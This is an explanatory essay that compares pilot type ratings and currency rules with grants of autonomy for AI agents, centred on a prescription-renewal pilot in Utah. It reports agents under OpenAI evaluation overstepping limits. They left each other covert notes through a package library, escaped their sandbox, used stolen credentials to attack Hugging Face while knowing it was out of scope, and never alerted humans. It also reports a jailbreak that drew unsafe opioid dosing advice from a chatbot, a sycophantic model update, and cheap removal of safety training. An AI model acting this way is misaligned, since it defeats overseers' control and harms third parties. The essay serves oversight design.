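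A serious violation should therefore trigger a review of all those grants without automatically ending them. Aviation law also allows partial measures. Under the eCFR's *Certificate actions appealable to the National Transportation Safety Board*, the FAA may suspend or revoke "all or part" of a pilot's certificate after an investigation. During a review, the regulator could require human approval for actions that are hard to undo, such as prescribing a blood thinner, and let the agent keep sending appointment reminders. A false alarm would then cause some delay and take up some staff time.

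The penalty also has to leave developers willing to report what they find. The airlines' objection to the FAA's first proposal is stronger here, because a developer often has the only logs of what its agent did. If any reported incident could shut down its whole business, the developer would have a reason not to look for incidents. A regulator could copy the drink-driving rule and be far more lenient with a developer that promptly reports a violation than with one that conceals it.

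Good conduct can also spread from one task to others. OpenAI reported in 2026 that training a model on realistic scenarios to be truthful and to accept correction improved its behaviour on several broader tests. In *Beneficial Trait RL*, Samyani and Jozdien (2026) reproduced the main results on a small open model from OpenAI, including better conduct in domains left out of the training. Their results on two other models were much weaker, which they attribute mostly to the quality of their training data and to newer models having less room to improve.

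But training a model to behave well is different from observing that it has. A developer that trains for honesty across many domains gives a regulator some reason to expect honesty in the next one, though the regulator would still want to test it. A clean record in handling refunds is much weaker evidence, because the refunds may never have tested the agent's honesty. The record would be stronger evidence if auditors had planted cases in which the agent could have hidden an error and got away with it.

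## Keeping a general-purpose system within a narrow grant

An honest agent can still do unauthorised work because a customer asked for it. Pilots rarely exceed their authority in this way, partly because they face many obstacles to doing so.

### What keeps an unrated pilot out of a jet

A private pilot without a Boeing 737 type rating would face several obstacles to flying one. The law forbids her to command it. No airline would put her on its roster, because airlines check pilots' records. The owner of a private jet would probably refuse too, since insurers usually cover only pilots with specified training and experience. The aircraft is also behind an airport fence, and she would probably die if she got it into the air.

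These obstacles can still fail. In August 2018, a Horizon Air ground worker with no pilot's licence took an empty turboprop airliner from Seattle–Tacoma airport and crashed it on an island a little over an hour later. He died, and the FBI concluded that he had crashed deliberately. Legal penalties and the fear of death did not deter him. Only a physical barrier could have stopped him, but he already had access to the aircraft because his job was to tow them.

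| Obstacle for the pilot | Nearest equivalent for an AI system |
|---|---|
| Law | Penalties for the developer or the company using the system |
| Employer | The company using the system, which may want it to do more |
| Insurer | An insurer that refuses to cover work outside the grant |
| Access to the aircraft | Permissions on tools and data |
| Risk of death | None |

The first three equivalents work only through the people responsible for the system. Insurers also have far less of a track record to judge by than they do in aviation. Training can make a model inclined to refuse some requests, but good conduct in one setting may not carry over to another. Limits on AI therefore have to rely much more on control of access than limits on pilots do.

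### Four ways to limit a system

The easiest way to limit a general-purpose model is to give it instructions. A company might instruct a prescription agent to discuss only renewals and pass everything else to a doctor. Doctronic's physicians have written guidelines for its models to follow. Instructions can express limits that ordinary code can't check, such as taking extra care with a patient who seems confused, and they prevent many accidental departures from the permitted task. But a model receives both its instructions and the user's messages as text, and it can't reliably distinguish which to follow. In MedCity News' *The Saga of Utah's Rx Refill Bot*, Peter Garraghan, founder of the security firm Mindgard, described this weakness as common to all large language models. A determined user can therefore sometimes get a model to exceed its limits.

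Permissions instead limit what a system can access. Under the security principle of least privilege, each program gets only the access its job requires. A renewal agent needs to read one patient's prescription record and submit a renewal. It doesn't need other patients' records, a web browser or a way to write new prescriptions. A user can't persuade the agent to use a tool it isn't connected to. But the agent can still make mistakes with the access it has, such as renewing a drug the patient should stop taking. Permissions can also be only as narrow as the software allows. A records system may offer permission to edit prescriptions but no separate permission to renew them at the same dose.

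A company can also put fixed rules between the model and whatever it acts on. The model proposes a prescription renewal, and ordinary code accepts or rejects it. Doctronic's drug list is such a rule. Matt Pavelle, the company's co-chief executive, told MedCity News that the Utah system also checks doses against outside clinical databases. These rules give the same answer no matter how persuasive the conversation is. They cannot catch a problem that nobody wrote a rule for, and even a correct rule gives a wrong answer if the patient's record is wrong.

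The most drastic option is a smaller model built for the task. A developer could train one to read a patient's answers and output only "renew" or "escalate". Such a model couldn't draft a contract or discuss opioids, so its abilities would roughly match its permissions, as a pilot's do. But it might lack the knowledge to recognise a case outside its scope. If a patient mentions in passing that her chest hurts when she climbs stairs, the system needs more medical knowledge than a routine renewal requires. A smaller model might also lose benefits that patients and pharmacists have described to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, such as service in several languages and more thorough medical histories, though the evidence for these is only anecdotal. Each new task would also need its own model.

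A company can combine these methods, for example by letting a general-purpose model talk to the patient while fixed rules control what reaches the pharmacy. Doctronic adds a second AI, which it calls a guardian, to watch conversations and intervene if something looks unsafe. The guardian may catch problems that the fixed rules don't cover, but a conversation that misleads one model could also mislead the other.

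### Whether text can authorize a prescription

Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* reported that Mindgard's researchers got Doctronic's public chatbot to give unsafe dosing advice for an opioid painkiller. Pavelle replied that the system in Utah is built differently, and that unsafe text from a chatbot "doesn't authorize a prescription". He also said Doctronic excludes controlled drugs from all its programmes, whatever appears in a conversation.

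The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy largely agreed. It concluded that the pilot's safeguards made harm to typical users much less likely, and that hard stops prevented unauthorized dispensing of controlled drugs. At the time, a licensed practitioner was still authorizing every request.

This is a good answer for opioids. If the code works as Pavelle describes, the pharmacy will receive nothing, whatever the model writes about an opioid.

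That answer is weaker for drugs on the list. Suppose a woman who takes lisinopril for her blood pressure has become pregnant, which makes the drug dangerous for the baby. Lisinopril is on the list, her dose matches her record and a doctor prescribed it. Unless there is a separate rule about pregnancy, only the conversation can reveal the problem. Once doctors stop checking each renewal in advance, the model's reading of that conversation will help determine whether the drug goes out. Although the text will not authorize the prescription by itself, the model could draw a mistaken conclusion from it that does.

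Pavelle acknowledged some uncertainty about people seeking improper doses of listed drugs, but doubted there was much of a black market for statins. He is probably right that few people would trick the software to get a cholesterol drug. The software is more likely to fail because an honest patient misunderstands a question, and an attack by security researchers is weak evidence of how often that happens.

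Garraghan said his firm, Mindgard, also had no way to prove or disprove the company's claim that a different version of the chatbot existed. The Next Web's *Utah let AI prescribe medicine* (2026), an opinion article in favor of the FDA setting the rules, called the difference between the two systems reassuring but not conclusive, which seems fair. The state could settle the matter by letting outside testers attack an exact copy of the live system, connected to a dummy pharmacy.

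### When one permission contains many tasks

Doctronic's software needs only a few well-defined actions, but many agents need broader tools, such as the ability to run code. An agent that can run code to tidy a spreadsheet may also be able to search files for passwords, contact other machines or start copies of itself, depending on what its computer can reach. A grant worded "may run code to prepare sales reports" therefore gives the agent the means to do many tasks besides the one it names.

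OpenAI encountered this problem in July 2026, when agents it was evaluating broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. The company was measuring how well its models could exploit software weaknesses. It put the agents in sandboxes, which were meant to be isolated from the internet, and let them download software packages from an internal library.

In May, according to OpenAI's technical report on the incident, agents in training runs began leaving notes for one another in the library. They used login details the company had given them for fetching software, so they did not have to break into anything. Permission to use the library had in effect included permission to communicate, which nobody had meant to grant. In July, agents exploited a flaw in the library to reach the internet. They found other people's login details exposed online and used some of them in the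 attack on Hugging Face.

OpenAI had already tried to narrow the permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool flagged unusual activity, and staff traced it to agents using the library as a message board, but the on-call team advised that the evaluation did not need to stop. A week later, heavy traffic from the agents made the library unavailable. The company then removed the shared login from new work, blocked the weaknesses it had found and restricted the kinds of requests agents could make. It resumed the tests on 7 July, and by the next day agents were exchanging notes through another feature of the same library.

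The agents' instructions did little to restrain them. For *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), Wijk and Cotra of METR and Greenblatt of Redwood Research, both AI safety organisations, examined about 1,300 transcripts at OpenAI's offices. They found that the agents had clear instructions to attack a particular target through one specified weakness, which was impossible for many of them. About 1,200 agents used the message board, and about 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mostly to learn how the evaluation scored them.

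Many of these agents recognised that Hugging Face was out of scope. One reasoned that the attack was "outside intended scope" but continued because its task was impossible and other agents were taking part. Another agent refused to join in, and one vetoed a plan to email a real researcher. But the investigators found no agent that tried to alert a human, and only a handful that considered it.

This incident is weak evidence about how often a billing agent would leave its scope. OpenAI had turned off its production safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and a research model it never intended to release did most of the damage. OpenAI believes those safeguards would have detected the activity as unsafe. The investigators also relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although that model had taken part in the attack. Still, the incident shows that a model can understand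 a limit and ignore it, so testing whether it understands its grant is not enough.

Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that researchers doubt better security controls alone will prevent similar incidents as agents become more capable. Some controls would have helped, such as giving each agent its own copy of the library so that the agents could not use it to exchange notes. But OpenAI would have had no reason to pay for thousands of copies unless it had recognized that agents could communicate through the library.

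### When permitted steps add up

The agents also divided up the work. One would ask a question, another would share a result, and a third would test an idea. Wijk and colleagues think the agents together reached goals that even a very long-running single agent of similar ability probably would not have. Limits set for each agent separately can fail to cover what agents achieve together.

The incident is an imperfect example of permitted steps producing a forbidden result, because many of its steps were plainly forbidden. A clearer example is a shop's customer-service agent that is allowed to change a customer's delivery address and send a replacement for a lost parcel. A thief who has got into someone's account can ask the agent to change the address and then to replace a parcel, and the shop will send him the goods.

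The shop could forbid that combination once someone had thought of it. But an agent with 20 permitted operations has 190 possible pairs and 1,140 possible sets of three, even ignoring order and repetition. An engineer might review every pair, but not every longer sequence.

Limiting the result is usually easier. The shop could require an employee to approve any free replacement going to an address less than a month old, however the order came about. If several agents can place orders, the rule has to cover all of them. This won't work for every harm, because some results are hard to recognise. Code can detect a parcel going to a new address much more easily than a confidential plan an agent has revealed over ten harmless-looking emails.

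### The assistant with no grant

A pilot who fails her 737 type-rating test can't rent another 737 and fly that instead, because the rule applies to every aircraft of that type. But a grant for an AI system restricts only the system that holds it. If Doctronic's software won't renew a woman's prescription, she can ask a general assistant whether to take the old tablets left in her cupboard.

Many people already have that choice. Consumer AI tools are spreading, but no medical device on the market uses generative AI in a regulated way, according to MedTech Dive. An FDA spokesperson told Perrone that the agency had not authorized any AI chatbots. Doctronic's Utah system may not handle opioids, but the company's public chatbot would discuss opioid doses.

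The general assistant still can't send her a new supply, because a pharmacist needs a valid prescription. A grant can therefore control an action that must go through a pharmacy, a bank or a government office, no matter how many unlicensed systems exist. It has much less control over advice, which a person can follow without anyone's permission.

This makes excessive caution harmful. Utah's software completed only about a quarter of the requests it received through September, and nobody has reported what the other patients did. Some presumably saw a doctor, but any who turned to a general assistant would have had no drug list, no record check and no doctor reviewing the answer. A regulator who tightens a grant should estimate how many people are likely to switch to a worse alternative.

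### Laws based on intended purpose

Medical device law could in principle cover the general assistant too, but it depends on what a product is for. Hardian Health's *The FDA's 2026 Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guidance Update* quotes the American definition, which covers products "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease" or in its treatment or prevention. This is easy to apply to a glucose meter. But suppose two companies use the same model, one in a product sold for diagnosing symptoms and the other in a writing assistant. Both products might give the same answer to a question about chest pain, yet the second company can say it never intended its product for medicine.

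On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on software that supports clinical decisions. Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) explains that the new guidance interprets an exemption Congress created in 2016, which depends partly on the software's intended use. The FDA's commissioner presented the guidance and another document released that day as promoting innovation in AI, but Gonzalez and Newberger's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (2026) points out that neither specifically mentions AI.

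The FDA addressed generative AI directly in a discussion paper of 18 August 2026, *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. The paper has less formal standing than draft guidance, and it leaves open whether the FDA would need new legal powers. It proposes judging risk by how far the software directs or takes action and by how much harm a wrong output could do. On this view, an output that tells a patient to change her dose is no less directive if it ends with "talk to your doctor".

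That would bring the law closer to a type rating, because regulation would depend on what the software does as well as on what its maker says. But it would apply only to software that counts as a device, and Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) notes that the FDA's paper does not explain which functions qualify. RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals, reports that the FDA's paper lists uncertainty about the limits of a device's intended use among the risks. Under the paper's approach, manufacturers would also evaluate the finished device, not the general model inside it, which fits the case for granting autonomy to deployed systems.

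The FDA also suggested a "competency assessment" loosely modelled on how doctors train and qualify. In *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to testing general competency and wants the agency to test each task a device is meant to perform. The Chamber's members include device makers and AI developers, who might find narrower tests cheaper, but aviation regulators would recognise the principle. But testing the listed tasks doesn't show what happens when a patient asks for something else. The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and formal rules could be years away.

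The European Union's AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models. Since 2 August 2025, developers have had to document these models for companies that build on them, and developers of the most powerful models have also had to assess and reduce large-scale risks. The European Commission has had the power to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026.

The Act's stricter rules for high-risk systems still depend mostly on intended purpose. If a company takes a general assistant and gives it a high-risk purpose, such as ranking job applicants, Article 25 treats that company as the provider of a high-risk system. The original developer must then give the company information and help, unless it has clearly ruled out such a change. EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone the high-risk rules until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and until 2 August 2028 for AI in products that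 other safety laws cover.

Article 25 makes sense when a company sets out to build a hiring product, but it is harder to apply when a manager pastes 40 applications into an assistant and asks for the best five. That one request changes the assistant's purpose, and the manager may not know that the change has legal consequences. The developer can forbid hiring decisions in its terms of use, but the model can still make them. The FAA avoids most of this trouble because it requires a type rating from whoever commands the jet, so it doesn't have to work out what Boeing intended.

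### Narrow permissions for a broad ability

A supporter of task-by-task grants can reply that none of this requires a model with narrow abilities. A bank clerk knows how to type a transfer for $10 million, but the bank's computer will reject it if her limit is $10,000. An AI system likewise acts through connections that a company gives it, and the company can limit what those connections allow, however much the model knows.

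This reply works well for prescription renewals, refunds and other jobs with a short list of actions that code can check. It works less well for an agent that needs to run code or browse the web, and hardly at all where the harm lies in the advice itself. Narrow permissions also make agents less useful, so companies will be tempted to widen them. A regulator could counter this by making the permissions part of the grant. An agent that acts only through a closed list of operations might be allowed to work unsupervised, while one with open-ended tools would need a sealed environment or a person's approval before its work affected anyone outside.

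The barrier also has to stop the system from getting around it, and it needs to be stronger the more the system can do with its tools. Pavelle says it is "absolutely impossible" for Doctronic's chatbot to change the code that restricts it. That is plausible if the chatbot can only submit requests to that code. It would be a much riskier assumption for an agent that could run programs on the same computer, because OpenAI's agents escaped through a flaw in the software meant to contain them.

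An examiner can test much of that barrier without running the model. She can send the pharmacy connection the worst requests she can think of, such as an opioid, a tripled dose or a renewal for a stranger, and check that it rejects every one. This test does not measure how often the system renews a permitted drug for someone who should no longer take it.

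## Renewal, lapse and the updated model

An examiner's test of the pharmacy connection is valid only until an engineer changes the connection. Pilots' test results also become outdated, because people forget. The FAA therefore distinguishes between holding a permission and being currently allowed to use it. A pilot certificate has no expiry date, but its holder can't use it fully unless she has flown recently and someone has checked her skills.

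### How a pilot's privileges lapse

The eCFR's *Recent flight experience* requires a pilot who carries other people to have made three takeoffs and three landings in the past 90 days. She must have made them in the same category and class of aircraft, and in the same type if the aircraft needs a type rating. To carry people at night, she must have made them at night. A pilot who has let this lapse can usually fix it herself by making three takeoffs and landings alone in a light airplane by day, and she can carry passengers that afternoon.

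The rule for flying through cloud is stricter. Within the past six months, she must have flown six instrument approaches, practised holding patterns, and followed courses using electronic navigation. If she hasn't, she has another six months to meet the requirement by practising in simulated conditions. If she still hasn't met it by then, she needs a proficiency check from an examiner, an instructor or another authorised person.

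A pilot can also lose the right to fly overnight. The eCFR's *Prohibition on operations during medical deficiency* bars her from flying while she knows of a condition that would disqualify her from the medical certificate she needs. She must ground herself even if nobody has suspended her.

A pilot needs a flight review every 24 months, with at least an hour of ground training and an hour in the air. The instructor chooses the manoeuvres, and one review covers every aircraft she is rated for.

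The rules are stricter for captains of jets and of other aircraft that need more than one pilot. Under § 61.58 of the eCFR, such a captain must have passed a proficiency check in some aircraft of this kind within the past 12 months, and in the particular type she is flying within the past 24. A captain who flies two types of business jet for a private owner can therefore take a check in one type this year and in the other next year, because each check meets the 12-month requirement for both. The FAA seems to assume that much of a captain's skill is common to all such aircraft, and that the rest fades slowly enough for a check every two years.

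The eCFR's *Pilot qualification* requires airline pilots to have made three takeoffs and landings in the type in the previous 90 days, while the eCFR's *Pilot in command* requires charter captains who fly by instruments to pass a check every six months.

### How fast flying skill fades

Some research supports these intervals. Mengelkoch, Adams and Gainer (1971) trained pilots to fly by instruments and retested them after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they were much worse at remembering procedures and keeping track of where they were. *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner et al., 2014) links that finding to today's rules. A pilot can still fly alone in clear weather after almost two years without flying, but loses the right to fly by instruments after six months.

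New pilots lose skill quickly. *Private Pilot Flight Skill Retention 8, 16, and 24 Months Following Certification* (Childs, Spears and Prophet, 1983), written for the FAA, reports tests of the same pilots using the same checklist of measurements each time. The table gives the percentage of measurements on which they performed correctly.

| Task | When certified | After 8 months | After 16 months | After 24 months |
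|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checks before takeoff, using a checklist | 100 | 98 | 100 | 94 |
| Radio communications | 100 | 93 | 87 | 74 |
| Landing at a controlled airport | 94 | 68 | 65 | 54 |
| Steep turns | 79 | 54 | 51 | 38 |

Across 27 tasks, the pilots' error rate rose by 29 percentage points to 38% in 16 months. The study was small, and only 21 of the original 42 pilots were available for the last check. They flew little in the second year, so the figures apply to pilots who had nearly stopped flying.

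Pilots who took about 40 hours of instrument training before the first recheck had lost 6 points by then, compared with 27 for those who took no extra training. The trained group also did better than pilots who had barely begun the course on nine tasks the course did not cover. That supports the FAA's practice of counting a check in one jet towards another. But the pilots could barely tell which of their skills had faded, which is a good reason to have someone else check them.

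Experienced pilots keep their basic handling skills better if they use them. In a test of 126 airline pilots, *Flying the Needles* found that recent practice predicted manual flying skill much better than time since flight school did. Long-haul pilots, who get less practice, did worse.

Casner and his colleagues tested 16 Boeing 747 pilots who flew often but usually left navigation to a computer. The pilots could still handle the aircraft, but when they had to navigate without the computer, only one completed the arrival, approach and missed approach without a significant error. Twelve of the 16 followed a faulty altimeter more than 300 feet off their assigned altitude. Pilots made more navigation errors the more often their thoughts wandered.

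Tracking only the time since a pilot last flew can miss this kind of loss. *Cognitive Skill Degradation* (Lubold, Finseth and colleagues, 2024) compared 24 airline pilots, some current and others away from flying for up to two years. Those away longest were slightly slower at gathering and combining information. But half of all the pilots had trouble programming a holding pattern, regardless of how recently they had flown.

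### What goes stale in an AI system

If a company switches off a prescription agent for a year and then turns it on again, the model will be unchanged, so it doesn't need to complete three practice renewals every 90 days. But the evidence about it goes out of date, because developers replace the model, companies change its instructions and tools, and customers start asking for different things.

An update can improve a model overall and still make it worse at particular tasks. In 2023, Chen, Zaharia and Zou compared the March and June versions of GPT-4. Its accuracy at telling prime numbers from composite ones fell from 84% to 51%, partly because the June version was less likely to reason step by step when asked. The older GPT-3.5 improved at the same task over that period, so a customer who used both models could not have guessed whether an update would help or hurt.

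Those models are long out of date, but a newer one had a similar problem. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made it flatter users and endorse their bad ideas, and withdrew it within days. The company's standard tests and a small user trial had looked good. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI's launch checks didn't include a test for flattery. These cases suggest that a better average is a poor reason to skip the retest, though they don't show how often updates cause damage in ordinary office work.

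Suppose 90% of an agent's work is refunds and 10% is cancellations. An update raises its success rate on refunds from 97% to 98% but lowers it on cancellations from 95% to 90%. The overall rate rises from 96.8% to 97.2%, but customers who want to cancel face twice as many errors.

Fine-tuning, meaning further training on a company's own examples, can weaken a model's safeguards as well as its skills. Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, cite work by Qi and colleagues in which even harmless training data weakened safeguards. In another study they cite, researchers removed the safety training from a version of Llama 2 for less than $200. Toh and Jain conclude that a safety evaluation of a model reveals little about versions that other people derive from it. They use this conclusion to argue against publishing the weights of the most powerful models, but it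 also applies to any clinic that adapts a model it has bought.

A system that hasn't been updated can still fail more often if the cases it handles change. Suppose an agent fails on 1% of honest refund requests and 20% of fraudulent ones. If fraud rises from 2% of requests to 10%, the overall failure rate rises from 1.4% to 2.9%.

The people who work with the system do forget, however. A doctor who used to check every renewal and now sees one in twenty is in much the same position as the 747 pilots, and she gets the difficult cases. An AI grant that relies on escalation therefore needs a recency rule for the people who handle the escalated cases.

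### Who holds the grant

Whether an update ends a grant depends on whether the grant belongs to the model, the deployed system or the company.

| Holder | The developer updates the model | A clinic fine-tunes it | A second clinic installs a copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | The new version needs its own grant | The altered model needs its own grant | The grant travels with the copy |
| Deployed system | The clinic retests its system | The clinic retests its system | The second clinic needs its own grant |
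| Company | The grant continues | The grant continues | The grant covers every clinic the company owns |

A grant to the model is easy to administer, since anyone can check whether two files are identical. But it would let a renewal agent work in a clinic whose records it can't read, if it had passed its test elsewhere. A grant to the company would remain valid even if all the software were replaced, unless another rule covered changes.

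*The AI Clinical Services Act* (Cicero Institute, 2026) gives the licence to a company. The company must keep a copy of each version it uses, including the weights and instructions, for two years so that an auditor can replay the decision in any patient's case. The act exempts components the company can't access, such as another firm's general-purpose language model, which makes most of the decisions in many products.

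The company must also report its performance every year, and the regulator may suspend the licence for "model drift". No clause requires approval before a new version goes into use. The act limits the company to services that match the technical specifications, training data and intended use it submitted, so replacing the model could put the company outside its licence, but the company would be the first to judge whether that had happened. If a bad version went into use just after an annual report, the regulator might not see the effect for a year, unless patients came to serious harm and the company reported it.

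Bergman's licence is much narrower. He told Penn LDI, a health economics institute at the University of Pennsylvania, that the licence would allow a specific model to do a defined set of tasks in one setting, such as a rural clinic, for a year or two at a time. He thinks clinical risk arises where a system is deployed, so each hospital should test the system on its own patients. He cites the Epic Sepsis Model as a warning that good results in a vendor's reports do not guarantee good results elsewhere.

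If the licence names a specific model, a strict reading would require each new version to repeat the medical examinations and the supervised period. Developers now release new versions every few months, so a clinic could spend most of its time in supervised periods or stay on an old model to avoid them. The old model might not remain available, though, because developers retire versions they host.

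Aviation's rules for changed aircraft designs fall between these extremes. Part 21 of the regulations divides changes by their effect. A minor change has no appreciable effect on such things as weight, strength or reliability, and the manufacturer can get it approved by a simple method agreed with the FAA. For a major change, the manufacturer must show that the altered aircraft still meets the rules. If the change is so extensive that the FAA would have to re-examine almost the whole design, the manufacturer must apply for a new type certificate.

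A firm that makes a major change to an aircraft designed by another company needs its own approval, usually a supplemental type certificate. This is a good model for a clinic that fine-tunes a developer's AI system. The clinic would have to show that its changes were safe, but not prove everything about the original system again.

The comparison breaks down when someone has to decide which changes are minor. An engineer who fits a new antenna can usually say which parts of the aircraft it affects, but a developer who retrains a model can't be nearly as sure what the retraining affects. Even aviation's categories are open to argument, since Boeing got the 737 MAX approved as an amendment to a type certificate from 1967.

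The deployed system seems the best holder of the rating, with a named company accountable for it. If the company opens a second clinic with the same software, it should be able to keep credit for the shared parts and test the system only with the new clinic's records, tools and patients.

### Approving changes in advance

The FDA comes closest to a working answer. A predetermined change control plan lets a manufacturer get permission for future changes when it first applies to sell a device. The manufacturer can then make the approved changes without a new application for each one, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Devices* (2024) explains. The FDA's current guidance is *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025).

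The Federal Register (2024) notice of an earlier version lists the three parts of a plan: the planned changes; the methods for developing, validating and introducing them; and an assessment of their impact. Suppose a company sells software that marks possible strokes on brain scans.

1. The company lists the specific changes it expects to make. It plans to retrain the software on scans from more hospitals and to accept images from a new scanner.
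2. For each change, it describes the data it will use, how it will keep test scans out of the training set, and what score the new version must reach. It might promise that the software will find at least 95% of strokes overall and do no worse than before on any scanner. It also explains how it will release the update and tell users.
3. It assesses the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together.
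4. The FDA reviews the plan along with the device. If it authorises the device, the plan becomes part of the authorisation.
5. When the company retrains the software, it runs the promised tests. If the new version passes, the company releases it and keeps the records. If it finds 96% of strokes overall but has become worse on an older scanner, the company leaves the old version in place.

If the company wants the software to look for brain tumours as well, it needs a new submission, because that is a new use. It also generally needs one to lower the 95% threshold, since that would change the plan itself. For other changes outside the plan, the ordinary device rules require a new submission if the change could significantly affect safety or effectiveness.

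A plan like this removes much of the reason to stay on an old version. It also sets the pass mark before anyone knows the result, so the company can't lower it to let a disappointing update pass.

Describing changes in advance suits a general-purpose model less well. The stroke company controls its own training, but a clinic that rents a language model may know only the next version's name and release date. The clinic can instead specify what must stay the same, such as the list of permitted drugs, the tools and the minimum score for each group of drugs, and promise not to switch until the new version has met every condition.

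The manufacturer also runs its own tests under the plan. For an AI grant, an independent evaluator could keep the test cases private and run them on each new version, which would cost little once the cases existed. The plan also leaves out changes that the company doesn't make, such as new fraud tactics and new medical guidelines.

### A renewal rule

A renewal rule for AI should therefore depend mainly on events, with a date as a backstop.

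| Event | What the company does immediately | Retest |
|---|---|---|
| New model version or fine-tuning | Keeps the approved version running | Every task in the grant, then live cases under supervision |
| New tool or wider permission | Leaves it switched off | Attacks on the new connection, and tasks that combine it with existing tools |
| New instructions | Keeps the old ones | All safety cases, and a sample of the tasks affected |
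| Shift in the cases | Sends the unfamiliar kind to a person | New cases of that kind |
| Serious incident | Requires human approval for the actions involved | Similar cases, after a fix |
| A year with none of these | Carries on | Recent cases, and a drill for the staff who take over |

A new model version requires the widest test because it can change how the agent performs every task at once. The FAA can let a captain alternate her checks between two jets because her skill in both fades gradually. The same arrangement would be unsafe for an agent that has just received a new model. But if a company changes only the instructions for refunds, and other tasks don't use them, cancellations should need only a short test.

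The company can reduce the cost of a full retest by giving both versions the same live requests and letting only the approved one act. Suppose they disagree on 60 of 3,000 requests. Reviewers who spend ten minutes on each disagreement will finish in 10 hours, whereas reading all 3,000 cases would take 500. If *b* is the number of cases the new version gets wrong and the old one got right, and *f* is the number it fixes, the failure rate on *n* requests changes by

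(*b* − *f*)/*n*.

With 35 new errors and 25 fixes, the new version fails about 0.3 percentage points more often. This method misses any mistake that both versions make, so it works only if the old version has passed a test large enough for the task. The reviewers should also read each of the 35 new errors, since one dangerous dosing error matters more than 25 corrected spelling mistakes.

No engineer causes a shift in the cases, so someone has to watch for it. The company could count each kind of request every month and retest the agent when one kind's share doubles or the agent starts escalating much more often. Those thresholds are guesses, and a regulator would have to adjust them with experience. New kinds of request are harder to count than known ones, so the company should also have someone read a few cases at random.

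The rule on medical conditions is a useful precedent for incidents. A company that knows its agent has started doubling doses should have to stop it without waiting for an order. The company should also be free to go back to an approved version at once, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o, if the old version still works with the current tools and records. Any other emergency repair is a new version, and a person should approve its actions until it passes the retest.

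If the developer is about to retire the approved version, the company has to test a replacement before the retirement date or return the work to its staff. Staff will manage the work better if they have practised, so once a year the company could switch the agent off for a day and have them do the prescription renewals, including a few planted cases with an outdated dose or a dangerous interaction.
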